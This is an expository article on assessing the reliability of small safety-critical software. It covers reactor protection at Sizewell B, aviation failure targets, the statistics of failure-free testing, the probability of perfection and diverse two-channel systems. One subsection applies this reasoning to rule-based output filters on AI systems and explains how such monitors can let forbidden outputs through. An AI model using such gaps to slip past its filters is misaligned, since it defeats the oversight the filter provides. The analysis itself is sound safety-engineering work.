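# Can exhaustive analysis justify near-zero failure claims for small safety-critical software?

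## The claim and the terms it uses

Safety engineers often back up a complex system with a much simpler one. The complex system performs most of the functions, and its designers accept that it will sometimes fail. The simple one does so little that people can examine it far more thoroughly. Some engineers argue that a thorough enough examination would justify claiming that it will never fail dangerously. Judging whether any evidence can support such a strong claim takes statistics and logic as much as engineering, and regulators of reactors and aircraft have had to make that judgment in practice.

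### Sizewell B

Sizewell B, a nuclear power station in England, has two separate systems that can shut down its reactor. The primary protection system runs on computers. In *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2012) put its software at about 100,000 lines. *The use of computers in safety-critical applications* (Littlewood, Bainbridge and Bloomfield, 1998) is the report of a study group that advised the British nuclear safety authorities. It counts about as much again in configuration data and, for comparison, gives the length of a modern novel as about 10,000 lines. Much of the bulk comes from extra functions, such as testing the system's own hardware and managing its redundant parts, and from making the system configurable so that later plants could reuse it. The secondary system does far less, is hard-wired, and does not depend on software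 to work correctly.

Each of the two systems is a *channel*, meaning that it can make the reactor safe without the other. A *demand* is an occasion on which a safety system must act, such as a reactor overheating. The *probability of failure on demand* (pfd) is the chance that the system fails on a demand drawn at random from real use.

The primary system's probability of failure on demand had to be no worse than 1 in 1,000, because nobody found it plausible to claim that so much code contained no mistakes. The secondary system had a tighter target, 1 in 10,000 according to Littlewood and colleagues, which still allowed for failures. Littlewood and Rushby suggest, with hindsight, that engineers might have claimed instead that the secondary system had no design faults at all. They think a regulator might accept high confidence in such a claim but would refuse certainty. The claim would cover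 only design. They set aside breakdowns such as burnt-out components because engineers understand these better and they cause fewer failures than design faults do.

The simple secondary system also did not cover every fault. In Hansard (1989), the record of the British Parliament, Michael Spicer, answering for the government while both systems were still being designed, said that the primary system would protect against all plant faults and the secondary against "the less unlikely" ones. Only the computers would therefore protect against the rarest faults, even if the wired system worked perfectly.

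The term "failure" needs equal care. The figure of 1 in 1,000 covered only failures to shut the reactor down and keep it safe afterwards. An unnecessary shutdown is a different, less serious kind of failure with its own requirement. The *critical property* of a system is the condition whose violation counts as a dangerous failure. Engineers take it from the safety argument for the whole plant rather than from the program's detailed specification, because detailed requirements are often wrong. A program is *perfect* if it will never violate its critical property, however long people use it. Some writers call such a program "fault-free".

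### Why software failures have a probability

Software does not wear out, and a program given the same inputs with the same timing does the same thing every time. A fault is a mistake in the program's requirements, design or code, and it causes a failure whenever the inputs that trigger it occur, until somebody repairs it. Software can still have a failure probability because, as Rushby (2009) explains in *Software Verification and System Assurance*, the circumstances that activate a fault occur at random.

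Suppose a shutdown program mishandles only one situation, a coolant leak while a particular sensor is out of service. If that situation makes up one demand in 2,000, the program's pfd is 1 in 2,000, even though nothing random happens inside the computer. The pfd depends on both the program and the plant's *operational profile*, which is the set of probabilities with which different demands occur in real use. The same program would have a lower pfd in a plant with better-maintained sensors, because this situation would arise less often.

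Uncertainty also comes from not knowing which untried inputs would cause a failure, since anyone who knew would repair the fault. Littlewood and colleagues also doubt that designers always know the full range of inputs a program will receive. Engineers reused guidance software from the Ariane 4 rocket in Ariane 5, and it failed on the new rocket's first launch in 1996, when it was exposed to higher accelerations than ever before.

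The same reasoning allows a pfd of exactly zero, because hardware components eventually fail but a program without faults does not. Some engineers concluded that they should aim for perfection and stop measuring failures. Littlewood's study group disagreed in 1998, holding that nobody could sustain a claim of complete perfection "even for programs of only relatively modest complexity". In 2012, Littlewood and Rushby treated perfection as a serious option for a simple channel. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because the study group was rejecting a flat assertion that failure is impossible, whereas the later paper assigns a probability to perfection.

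### One in a billion per flight hour

The best-known number for a failure that should never happen comes from aviation. Under the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, a catastrophic failure condition (one that would kill several people, usually with the loss of the airplane) must be "extremely improbable". That means that nobody anticipates it during the total operational life of all airplanes of one type. Rushby turns the phrase into a number. Take a type with 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years:

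100 × 3,000 × 33 = 9,900,000, or about 10⁷ flight hours.

Suppose that analysts find ten potentially catastrophic conditions in each of ten subsystems, 100 in all. If the whole fleet is to get through its life without a catastrophe, each condition can have only a hundredth of one event in that time:

1 ÷ (100 × 10⁷) = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, or one in a billion.

A condition at exactly that rate has about a 1% chance of occurring at some point in the fleet's life, so "not anticipated" is accurate for each condition on its own. But a hundred such conditions would together produce one catastrophe on average.

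European regulators published a different derivation in *System Design and Analysis*, older guidance from the Joint Aviation Authorities. It starts from accident history, which showed about one serious accident per million flight hours, with about a tenth of these due to the aeroplane's systems. That gives one accident in ten million hours for all systems together. The regulators then divided this allowance among 100 failure conditions, a number they admitted was arbitrary. Both derivations use the same round figure of 100, so their agreement means less than it seems to.

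The figure is also hard to apply to software. The FAA took its values from the Concorde programme and offers them only for hazards that are "statistically controllable". It also warns that meeting the number is not enough if experience indicates that the failure can occur. The JAA excluded software from the method because it judged that nobody could feasibly assess the number and kinds of errors left after design and testing, and it referred manufacturers to separate software standards. Testing cannot show that software meets the figure, because a failure rate of one in a billion would take far too long to observe.

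A rate per hour and a pfd are also different quantities. A flight control system works continuously, so engineers give it a rate; a protection system waits for demands, so they give it a pfd. The frequency of demands connects them:

dangerous failures per hour = demands per hour × pfd.

To limit dangerous failures to one in a billion hours, a system needs a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of about 1 in 100,000 if it faces one demand a year, but 1 in a trillion if it faces a thousand demands an hour. Readers can therefore learn little about safety from a pfd unless they also know how often demands occur.

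### Correct, reliable, perfect

People who defend a small safety-critical program tend to switch between three claims without distinguishing them: that it meets its specification, that it fails less than once in some number of demands, and that it probably never fails.

A program is correct if it does what its specification requires. A formal proof can establish this mathematically, but a correct program may still be dangerous because the specification may be wrong. For example, if the specification calls for a shutdown when the coolant reaches 340 degrees but the reactor needs one at 330, a correct program could let the core overheat. Littlewood and colleagues report that a high proportion of serious design faults begin with somebody misunderstanding what the system should do. A program can also be perfect without being correct, if it always shuts the reactor down when it should but writes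 the wrong date in its log.

Reliability here means a failure frequency below one in N demands under a given operational profile, the mix of demands expected in real use. Software can meet this standard and still contain faults, provided their triggers are rare. A tester can estimate reliability without understanding the program, by running demands in that mix and checking every response. Rushby considers such testing feasible for modest targets, down to about one failure in 10,000 demands.

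"Probably never fails" combines an absolute property, perfection, with a doubt about whether this program has it. The *probability of imperfection* is an assessor's probability that a given program is not perfect. It puts a ceiling on the chance of failure, by a short argument. A perfect program cannot fail, so a failure requires an imperfect one:

P(fails on a demand) = P(imperfect) × P(fails on that demand, if imperfect).

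The last factor cannot exceed 1, so the probability of failure on a demand is no greater than the probability of imperfection, even if the assessor assumes that an imperfect program fails every time.

An assessor who puts the probability of imperfection at 1 in 100 can promise only that the next demand has at most a 1 in 100 chance of failing, which is ten times worse than for a program with a known pfd of 1 in 1,000. But over 10,000 independent demands, the program with the known pfd has only about one chance in 22,000 of never failing, while the possibly perfect program has at least a 99% chance. That 99% still holds after a million demands, because a perfect program stays perfect as long as neither it nor its surroundings change. This makes the claim attractive to anyone who needs a system to run for decades without failing.

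A claim of perfection is also easier to refute. A program can fail in a test and still have an acceptable pfd, but Littlewood and Rushby hold that a single failure or fault found during the final assessment invalidates a claim of perfection, and that the engineers must then replace the whole channel.

Simplicity matters to perfection because the evidence has to cover every case. *Exhaustive analysis* examines every input and internal state in its scope, by running them all, by model checking (in which a tool explores every state that the program can reach) or by proof. Running every case soon becomes impractical as the number of inputs grows. Littlewood's study group imagined a system that reads 50 sensors, each on a scale of 100 points. It has 100⁵⁰ possible inputs, and at one test a second a complete run would take about 10⁹² years. Three sensors on a ten-point scale give only 1,000 inputs,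 which a tester could work through in 17 minutes. Proof doesn't require running each case, but it needs a specification, and a long specification is as likely to contain mistakes as a long program. Somebody has to read the specification and judge whether it captures the critical property, which is easier when it is one page long than when it is five hundred.

Extra functions do harm even when they have nothing to do with safety, because a fault in one may corrupt the critical functions. The study group saw essentially one practical way to claim perfection with respect to dangerous faults, which was to isolate the critical functions from everything else so that engineers could reason about them alone. The primary system at Sizewell B was a bad candidate for such a claim because it included self-tests and provision for future plants.

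### Chance in the world and doubt about it

The word "probability" can refer to two kinds of uncertainty, which Rushby illustrates with a coin. *Aleatory* uncertainty is chance in the world. Nobody can predict the next toss, even of a coin known to be fair, and no amount of study removes this uncertainty. *Epistemic* uncertainty is doubt about the world, such as not knowing whether the coin is fair, and it shrinks as we observe more tosses.

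For a probability of failure on demand (pfd), chance and the assessor's lack of knowledge are clearly distinct. Which demand comes next is a matter of chance, and the pfd is the probability that the software will fail on it. The assessor does not know the pfd's true value, but holds a range of beliefs about it and narrows that range by testing.

A 1 in 100 probability of imperfection is harder to interpret, because a finished program either has a dangerous fault or has none. Littlewood and Rushby consider all the programs that comparable teams might have written for the same problem with the same methods. The probability of imperfection is the chance that a program drawn at random from this population has a dangerous fault. The population is imaginary, so nobody can count it. In practice, the number is a measure of how strongly an assessor believes, after the tests, the proofs and the reading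 of the code, that a fault remains. Littlewood and Rushby say explicitly that such numbers represent the assessor's beliefs.

Two competent assessors can therefore give different figures from the same evidence, and no later observation of that one program will show which figure was right. A dangerous failure would prove the program imperfect, but not that 1 in 100 had been a bad estimate. An assessor's confidence can also change while the program stays the same. If the primary system fails in testing, an assessor may begin to suspect that everyone misread the requirements, and so trust the secondary system less. Doubts that apply to both channels limit how much a second channel can add, however simple it is.

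### Filters on the output of AI systems

The same argument might now also apply to a *rule-based output filter*, a fixed program with no learned parts that passes or blocks each output of an AI system by written rules. The closest design in the older literature is Littlewood and Rushby's monitored architecture, in which a complex channel performs the system's function and a simple monitor raises an alarm that makes other systems ignore the channel's output. For a filter, a demand is the arrival of a forbidden output, and the critical property is that no such output gets through. The ban on learned parts has a precedent. Littlewood's study group judged systems that learn unfit for the most safety-critical uses, partly because their reliability may change as they evolve. A filter may be small enough for exhaustive analysis, but it can face far more demands than a reactor protection system does.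 If a thousand forbidden outputs reach it every hour, a pfd of 1 in 1,000, the figure that Sizewell B's primary system had to meet, would let one through every hour on average. Its designers also have to define "forbidden" in terms that a program can check, and even a flawless filter will pass anything that the definition leaves out.

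## What failure-free testing can show

Running a safety program provides the most direct evidence about it. Testers simulate a demand, check that the program responds correctly, and repeat. If the program never fails, they can claim that its probability of failure on demand (pfd) is probably low, and use a short calculation to find how low.

Suppose the pfd is q. The program passes one test with probability 1 − q, and it passes n independent tests with probability

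(1 − q)ⁿ.

A program with a pfd of 1 in 1,000 has a 37% chance of passing 1,000 tests without failing, so passing them all is weak evidence. The chance of passing 4,603 tests is 1%, and it is even smaller for a program with a higher pfd. Testers who see no failures in 4,603 tests can therefore claim a pfd of 1 in 1,000 or better with 99% confidence. For a small pfd q, the number of tests needed is close to 4.6 ÷ q, so showing a pfd ten times lower takes ten times as many tests. Even 95% confidence requires about 3 ÷ q tests. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, reproduce the same figures from IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics, although they reject the method for most software.

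At Sizewell B, the target for the primary protection system corresponds to 4,603 failure-free tests, and the target for the secondary system to about 46,000. At one simulated demand a minute, the first set would take three days and the second a month. Testing to a target of one failure in a million demands would take almost nine years.

"99% confidence" means that a program worse than the target would pass the test at most 1% of the time. To say that this program is 99% likely to meet the target, an assessor also needs a *prior*, an opinion about the program formed before the tests, which Bayes' theorem combines with the results. An assessor who starts by treating every pfd between 0 and 1 as equally likely needs 4,602 successes, so the two methods differ by a single test. But that prior is a strange one for a carefully built safety system, since it gives even odds that the system fails on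 more than half its demands.

### Conditions on the tests

The calculation assumes that testers draw demands from the operational profile, the mix of demands that the plant will produce. For example, the shutdown program that mishandles only a coolant leak while a particular sensor is out of service will fail on one demand in 2,000. There is a 10% chance that 4,603 tests drawn from the real mix would all miss this fault, but if the testers always simulate working sensors, no number of tests will reveal it.

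Testers also need to know the correct response to every test. They usually get it from a second program or a model of the plant. If the people who wrote that program or model misread the requirements in the same way as the programmers, wrong responses will count as successes. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, give faulty checking of responses and unrepresentatively easy tests as two reasons why unreliable software might pass a long series of tests.

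The result holds only for the version tested, on the same hardware. Daniels and Tudor would restart the count after any change to the software, unless somebody can justify keeping the earlier results.

If the software fails during the tests, the engineers will repair the fault. Littlewood and Wright showed in 1997 that, instead of restarting the count from zero, it is more cautious to keep the failure on the record and assume that the repair achieved nothing. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) reports that, on that assumption and with the prior that treats every pfd as equally likely, one failure raises the required total from 4,602 demands to 9,229, and two failures raise it to 13,855.

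### Where testing runs out

Flight control software has to meet targets far beyond these numbers. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system fails on average once in 10¹⁰ hours, so observing one failure would take about 1.14 million years with a single copy and 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once. They add that fault-tolerant systems usually cost too much to test more than ten copies.

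They also considered whether testers could reach the target sooner by repairing faults as they find them and projecting the improvement. They used data from six experimental programs. In one, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to less than 0.001 after the sixth. If the same trend continued, testers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years. The corresponding times for the other five programs ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

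Frequent faults show up early and leave the rare ones behind. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, describe a command and control system whose total time on test grew almost twelvefold between its 40th and 130th failures, while the mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

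Butler and Finelli found an exception that matters for small protection systems. If a system receives inputs rarely and each test runs quickly, testers can simulate centuries of use in a short time. At a tenth of a second per test, testing to the same one-in-a-billion target would take 1.14 million years for a system with ten inputs a second, but 1.3 years for one with an input a day and 16 days for one with an input a month. They warn that systems with infrequent inputs usually take longer to process each one, and that checking the answer may take longer than producing it.

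The same reasoning applies to protection systems that may fail dangerously only once in a billion hours. If such a system faces one demand a year, its pfd must be no higher than about 1 in 100,000. Showing this with 99% confidence takes some 460,000 tests without a failure, which would last less than a year at a minute each. If the system faces a thousand demands an hour, its pfd must be no higher than 1 in a trillion, and the testing would take about 146 years even at a thousand tests a second.

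### What an assessor already believes

Littlewood and Strigini put the limits of testing in a form that is easy to remember. Imagine an observer who has no opinion about a program and sees it run for t₀ hours without failing. Under their model of ignorance, the chance that it will run for another t hours without failing is

t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t).

An observer who knows only that a program has run for some time without failing should give even odds that it will run that long again without failing. To give even odds on a billion failure-free hours, the observer must first see a billion of them. Littlewood and Strigini admit that this degree of ignorance is unrealistic, since engineers normally know something about how a program was developed.

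Prior knowledge helps less than one might hope. In one worked case, a program must have an even chance of running for a million hours without failure, but it can be tested for only 1,000. The observer must already give the program a 46% chance of lasting a million hours for 1,000 failure-free hours to raise that to 50%, so nearly all of the final confidence comes from before the tests.

They did not think a good record or a proof was enough to justify such strong opinions. If a team's last ten programs all succeeded, and an assessor knows nothing else, their formula gives the next one an 11 in 12 chance of success. They thought proof might eventually give "practically complete" assurance for small, well-understood problems, but wrote in 1993 that it could not yet do so for any problem. Later work has kept their arithmetic, but the assessor now starts with a belief about whether the program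 can fail at all, rather than about how rarely it fails.

### Adding a probability of perfection

Let p be the probability that a program is perfect, and let q be its pfd if it is imperfect. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, write the chance of surviving n independent demands as

p + (1 − p)(1 − q)ⁿ.

If a program has probability p of being perfect, and otherwise fails each demand independently with probability q, then its probability of surviving n demands is p + (1 − p)(1 − q)ⁿ. As n grows, the second term shrinks towards zero while the first stays the same, so the total can never fall below p.

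With p = 0.9 and q = 1 in 1,000, the chance of surviving 1,000 demands is about 94%. For 10,000 demands it is within a hundredth of a percentage point of 90%, and it remains so for ten million. An imperfect program would almost certainly fail over that many demands, so the assessor's remaining confidence comes almost entirely from the chance that the program is perfect.

Strigini and Povyakalo (2013) point out in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions* that, without any claim of perfection, engineers would have to demonstrate a pfd of about 1 in 100,000 to reach the same 90% over 10,000 demands. They add that the floor doesn't depend on the operational profile either. If a plant starts having more coolant leaks and fewer power surges, the pfd of a faulty program may change, but a perfect program still handles them all. The value of p carries over to a new plant as long as the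 range of possible demands and the required responses are the same.

A high p is not enough by itself, though. Strigini and Povyakalo imagine avionics software with a 90% chance of having no catastrophic fault, which they consider enough to satisfy the regulatory wording that nobody should anticipate a catastrophe during the life of the fleet. But if a fault would cause a catastrophe on 1% of flights, the chance of one on the first flight is 10% of 1%, or 1 in 1,000, which no regulator would accept. A limit on q is therefore also necessary, and testing can help to supply one.

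### The worst case after clean tests

A full Bayesian calculation needs the assessor's probability for every possible value of q, and Strigini and Povyakalo doubt that anyone can give these accurately. Weather forecasters and bookmakers become good at judging probabilities because they soon find out whether they were right, whereas an expert in critical software sees few products and hardly ever learns their true pfd. So Strigini and Povyakalo ask the assessor only for p, then find the value of q that gives the worst forecast. This is an example of *conservative Bayesian inference*, which computes the most pessimistic forecast consistent with the few beliefs that an assessor can defend.

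If the program has already handled k demands without failing, the chance that it will handle m more is

[p + (1 − p)(1 − q)ᵏ⁺ᵐ] ÷ [p + (1 − p)(1 − q)ᵏ].

The denominator is the chance of the successes already seen, and the numerator is the chance of those successes followed by m more. After clean tests, it is optimistic to assume that a faulty program would fail often, because such a program would already have failed, so the clean record suggests that the program is perfect. A very small q also gives a good forecast, since even an imperfect program would then probably survive. The worst value of q lies between these extremes, where a fault is rare enough to have escaped the tests but common enough to cause failures later.

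Take p = 0.9, with 10,000 failure-free demands seen and 100,000 still to come. The following table tries several values of q.

| Pfd if imperfect (q) | Chance that an imperfect program passes the 10,000 | Chance that it then survives 100,000 more | Forecast for the actual program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.005% | almost zero | over 99.99% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 37% | 0.005% | 96.1% |
| 1 in 40,000 | 78% | 8% | 92.7% |
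| 1 in 100,000 | 90% | 37% | 94.2% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99% | 90% | 99.1% |

If p = 0.9 is right and the demands are independent, the program has at least about a 92.7% chance of surviving the next 100,000 demands, whatever the pfd of an imperfect version. The chance is lowest when q is about 1 in 40,000.

Most of that figure comes from p. The guarantee was already 90% before any testing, and 10,000 failure-free demands raised it by less than three percentage points. An observer with the same test results but no opinion about whether the software is perfect would use Littlewood and Strigini's rule and get 10,000 ÷ 110,000, or 9%. The tests raise the guarantee more over a shorter future, to 97.4% for 10,000 further demands and 99.6% for 1,000.

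When the numbers of past and future demands are large, only their ratio matters. Strigini and Povyakalo consider a safety system in a car model, with p = 0.5. After one year without a failure across the whole fleet, the chance of another such year is above 80% if the fleet stays the same size.

The worst q depends on which figure the assessor is calculating, so an assessor who wants a different figure has to search again. Strigini and Povyakalo warn against taking the distribution that gives the worst survival forecast and using it to calculate another figure, such as the updated probability that the program is perfect, because the result might be far too favourable. For example, if the assessor assumes that an imperfect program would fail on nearly every demand, even a few successes make perfection look very likely.

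### Bootstrapping an aircraft fleet

Rushby and colleagues use this method to explain how regulators can approve aircraft software that nobody could have tested enough. They treat each flight as one demand. A successful aircraft type may make between 100 million and a billion flights in its lifetime, whereas the tests before certification might provide only 1,000. With so few tests compared to future flights, the guarantee for the whole life of the fleet is barely above p.

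But regulators don't need the whole forecast at the start. Only a few aircraft fly at first, and the authorities need confidence in perhaps the next six months. If those months will bring 1,000 flights, then 1,000 clean test flights and p = 0.9 give at least a 97.4% chance of no catastrophic software failure. After six months without such a failure, there are 2,000 clean flights on record, which support the same forecast for the next 2,000. Rushby and colleagues call this "bootstrapping", because each period of safe operation supplies evidence for the next, larger one.

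The guarantee depends only on the ratio of new flights to past flights, so it doesn't improve while each new period contains as many flights as the entire past. It rises once the fleet stops growing and its history becomes long compared with the next six months. The chance of getting through ten periods without a failure, when each has a guarantee of 97.4%, is at least 90%. Multiplying the ten guarantees gives only 77%, which is too low because each period has its own worst value of q, and a single program cannot have all of those values at once.

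Rushby and colleagues claim that this is the first scientific explanation of how certification works in commercial aviation. They published it as a proposal and still wanted to ask certifiers how many of 100 approved systems they would expect ever to fail because of a given kind of flaw, and whether the argument matched their own reasoning. If certifiers don't hold beliefs like p, the account shows that their practice could be rational but doesn't explain why they follow it.

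The argument also depends on responding to any catastrophic failure. Each forecast assumes that none has occurred so far, and the first one disproves the claim of perfection on which the forecast rests. People on the early flights take a risk, and the results of those flights then reassure later passengers.

### More detailed beliefs, and what one failure does

Strigini and Povyakalo's assessor gives a single number, p, and doesn't estimate how bad an imperfect program might be. Salako and Muhammad solve the problem for an assessor who can divide the possible pfd values into ranges and give each range a probability, for example 90% for perfection, 9% for an imperfect program with a pfd below 1 in 100,000, and so on. Their theorem gives the worst distribution that fits these probabilities. In that distribution, all the probability in each range sits at a single point, and a computer can find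 the points quickly by solving a pair of equations. Strigini and Povyakalo's result is the special case with only two ranges, perfection and everything else.

Salako and Muhammad use the theorem to show how much a claim can depend on an apparently harmless assumption. With a prior that treats every pfd as equally likely, 4,602 failure-free demands justify claiming a 99% chance that the next 46 will also be failure-free. They then keep only the probabilities that this prior gives to a very low range of pfd, a slightly higher range and everything above. An assessor who assumes only those probabilities needs between about 39,000 and 47,000 failure-free demands to make the same claim. Assuming the smooth shape of the original prior, which no evidence supported, had removed the need for about nine-tenths of those demands.

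Failures hurt the cautious assessor even more. If the assessor has divided programs only into perfect and imperfect, one failure shows that the program is imperfect, and the assessor has no upper limit on its pfd. The guaranteed chance of future survival falls to zero and stays there however many successes follow. Salako and Muhammad defend this result, arguing that an assessor who made no prior claim about how reliable imperfect programs are has no basis for trusting one. To regain confidence after a failure, the assessor must have had evidence beforehand that the program would be very reliable even if it was not perfect.

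### When tests resemble each other

All of these calculations treat demands as independent, meaning that the result of one does not change the chances of failure on the next. Salako and Zhao think this is reasonable for a system that faces rare demands and returns to the same state between them. But dangerous inputs may arrive in groups, as when an aircraft flies through rough weather, and one failure may corrupt the program's memory and cause others.

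Salako and Zhao test how much such doubts matter by adding one quantity to the model, the probability that one failure is followed by another. If this equals the pfd, the tests are independent. If it is higher, failures cluster, and so do successes. They consider assessors who want to show a pfd of 1 in 10,000 or better, and who give a 5% chance that results cluster and a 5% chance that results tend to alternate. At first, confidence rises with each successful test, almost as it would under independence. Then it levels off, and after enough successes it falls towards zero.

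This counterintuitive result arises because, as the clean run grows longer, the most pessimistic assessor comes to suspect that the tests keep repeating one easy case. In the extreme case of clustering, every demand has the same outcome as the first. A program with a pfd of 1 in 5,000, twice as bad as the target, would then pass a million tests with a probability of 99.98%. Under independence, any pfd above zero makes a million successes less likely than a thousand. Allowing for results that alternate makes no visible difference, because such a program would soon have failed.

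In a follow-up, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) conclude that testing can be futile if the assessor starts with too little confidence, because favourable results will eventually lower that confidence. They also find that a clean run can give less confidence than a run with some failures. An isolated failure surrounded by successes is evidence against clustering, which a clean run can never provide.

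This outcome changes if the assessor believes the program may be perfect, because a perfect program would also produce an endless run of successes. If the assessor assigns 90% probability to perfection and 5% to a bad program with strongly clustered results, no number of clean tests can push confidence below about 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.05), or 95%. In preliminary results, Salako and Zhao also find that doubts about independence reduce confidence much less when the assessor allows some chance of no faults, even after a very large number of successful tests.

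### Is software failure random at all?

Daniels and Tudor reject the whole approach for most software. Hardware fails through corrosion, fatigue and variation in manufacture, and engineers know from long experience how often each occurs, but software has nothing comparable. They think statisticians treat each run of a program like a coin toss, with the same chance of success every time, and that this assumption is usually false.

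Daniels and Tudor give the example of a program that adds one to a counter each time it runs. After reaching 65,535, the counter returns to zero and causes a wrong output. Testers who run the program 65,535 times will see no failures. By the usual calculation they can claim, with 99% confidence, a pfd better than about 1 in 14,000, yet the program will fail on the next run. Another program mishandles 29 February. If it starts on 1 March 2016, it will run correctly for 35,040 hours and then fail on 29 February 2020. Daniels and Tudor also object to adding up hours from different machines, because running a million copies for one hour each does not show that any of them would last for two.

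Defenders of the statistical approach reply, as Rushby does, that chance enters through the circumstances that trigger a fault. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* adds that engineers call software failures "systematic" but misread the word. The word describes how a fault produces a failure, so it gives no reason to do without probability.

This reply refutes the claim that probability has no place in software. Someone who doesn't know about the counter is uncertain whether the next run will fail, and can express that uncertainty as a number. But the test-count formula is also valid only if the chance of failure is the same on every trial and the trials are independent, and the counter violates both conditions.

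Better sampling solves part of the problem. In the leap-year example, the date is effectively an input. If testers set the clock to a random day in a four-year cycle before each of 4,603 tests, they would have about a 96% chance of hitting 29 February at least once. The 35,040 failure-free hours were misleading because they covered the dates in order and stopped one day too early. Testers can likewise start each test with the counter at a random value, as if the program had already been running for months. They would probably still miss the counter fault in 4,603 tests, because it occurs at only one of 65,536 values. But they would be right to claim a pfd better than 1 in 1,000, provided the plant calls on the program at random points in its count.

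However, testers can only randomise what they know about. A large program may depend on stored files, other programs on the same machine and its memory contents, and Daniels and Tudor are right that nobody can easily list all of these. A small program depends on far fewer. They concede that the coin-toss model may be justified for a software interlock, a program that permits or blocks an action, if it is pure logic and stores nothing between runs. The statistical method is therefore most defensible for the programs that are also easiest to analyse completely.

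Their objection does not affect the floor p. A perfect program survives every demand, whether or not the demands resemble each other, and a clean test record can never make perfection less likely. In the worked example, an assessor who drops the independence assumption entirely loses the 2.7 percentage points gained from testing but keeps the 90%. That 90% must then be the probability that the program is correct for every date, counter value and length of operation. Daniels and Tudor would seek this assurance from formal proof and better requirements, supported by testing. They also say that the honest figure for a program's reliability is either one or zero. This is the same division between perfect and imperfect programs that p describes, but p also expresses the assessor's doubt about which kind this program is.

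## How a simple second channel lowers the failure probability

Over a long life, most of an assessor's confidence in a single program comes from the probability that it is perfect. In a system with two channels, a high probability that one channel is perfect also lowers the chance of failure on any single demand, because the system fails only if the demand defeats both channels. Engineers call this design "one-out-of-two", and Sizewell B's two protection systems are an example.

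### Why two pfds cannot be multiplied

Suppose each channel has a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of 1 in 1,000. If the channels failed independently, both would fail on one demand in a million. But Knight and Leveson found in an experiment that programs written by separate teams tend to fail on the same demands.

Eckhardt and Lee explained this in 1985 by supposing that some demands are harder than others. The *difficulty* of a demand is the chance that a program picked at random from all those a team might have written would fail on it. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the idea to teams that use different methods, so that a demand can be hard for one team and easy for the other. If θA and θB are the difficulties of a random demand for the two teams, then

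P(both fail) = pfdA × pfdB + Cov(θA, θB).

The last term is the covariance, which is positive if demands that are hard for one team tend to be hard for the other.

For example, suppose one demand in 100 is hard. On a hard demand each team's program has a 1 in 10 chance of failing, and on other demands it never fails. Each channel then has a pfd of 1 in 1,000, but both fail together with probability

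1/100 × 1/10 × 1/10 = 1 in 10,000.

That is a hundred times worse than the simple product, and almost all of it comes from the covariance.

The covariance can also be negative. If the demands that are hard for one team are easy for the other, the channels fail together less often than independent ones would. But Littlewood and Povyakalo (2013), in *Conservative bounds for the pfd of a 1-out-of-2 software-based system*, doubt that anyone could be certain of this for a particular pair of channels. The formula can't establish it either. Popov and Strigini (1998) point out in *Conceptual Models for the Reliability of Diverse Systems* that the formula gives the average result for a randomly chosen pair of programs, whereas an assessor has to judge one specific pair.

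Some engineers multiply the pfds anyway and rely on having used pessimistic figures for each channel. Littlewood and Povyakalo discussed this with engineers who were licensing a protection system with a target of one failure in a million demands. The engineers claimed a pfd of 1 in 10,000 for one channel and 1 in 100 for the other, believed that both were much better than that, and expected the margin to cover any tendency of the channels to fail together. But nobody knew the size of the margin or the strength of that tendency, so nobody could say whether the margin was large enough.

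Littlewood and Povyakalo instead ask the assessor for the probability that the channels fail together no more often than independent ones would. Suppose two channels have known pfds of 1 in 1,000 and the assessor is 90% confident of this. The worst case is a 10% chance that the channels always fail together, which gives an overall pfd of about 1 in 10,000. After 2,000 demands without a system failure, the worst-case pfd falls to about 2 in 100,000, which is still about twenty times the product of the two channels' pfds (1 in 1,000,000).

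### Replacing one pfd with a probability of imperfection

Littlewood and Rushby avoid the covariance by describing the two channels differently. Channel A is complex and will sometimes fail, so they give it a pfd, pA. Channel B is simple and may be perfect, so they give it a probability of imperfection, pB. We assume for now that the assessor knows both numbers.

On any demand, A either fails or succeeds, and B is either perfect or imperfect, which makes four combinations. The system cannot fail if A succeeds or if B is perfect, so only one combination matters:

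P(system fails) = P(system fails | A fails and B is imperfect) × P(A fails and B is imperfect).

The vertical bar means "given that". The first factor is the chance that an imperfect B fails on a demand that has already defeated A. It depends on how far the two channels' failures overlap, which nobody knows, so Littlewood and Rushby replace it with 1, its largest possible value:

P(system fails) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect)
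= P(A fails | B is imperfect) × pB.

The last step uses the fact that perfection does not depend on the particular demand. If an assessor learned that B had failed on this demand, the demand would look like a hard one, and A would be more likely to fail on it too. Learning that B is imperfect is different. It means that B fails on some demand somewhere, which is no clue to whether this demand is hard. P(A fails | B is imperfect) is therefore simply pA, and

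P(system fails) ≤ pA × pB.

Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017), in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, justify this step by imagining two urns. The first contains a ball for every possible demand, which is black if A fails on that demand. The second contains a ball for every program that B's developers might have written, which is black if the program is unsatisfactory. One ball is drawn at random from each urn, and neither draw affects the other. The step would not hold if an adversary could study B's faults and then choose the demands.

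Suppose, in the earlier example, that one in ten of the programs B's team might have written fails on every hard demand, and the rest are perfect. B's average pfd is still 1 in 1,000, but its probability of imperfection is 1 in 10. The new bound is 1/1,000 × 1/10 = 1 in 10,000, which is exactly how often both channels fail together. Multiplying the two pfds gave an answer a hundred times too low.

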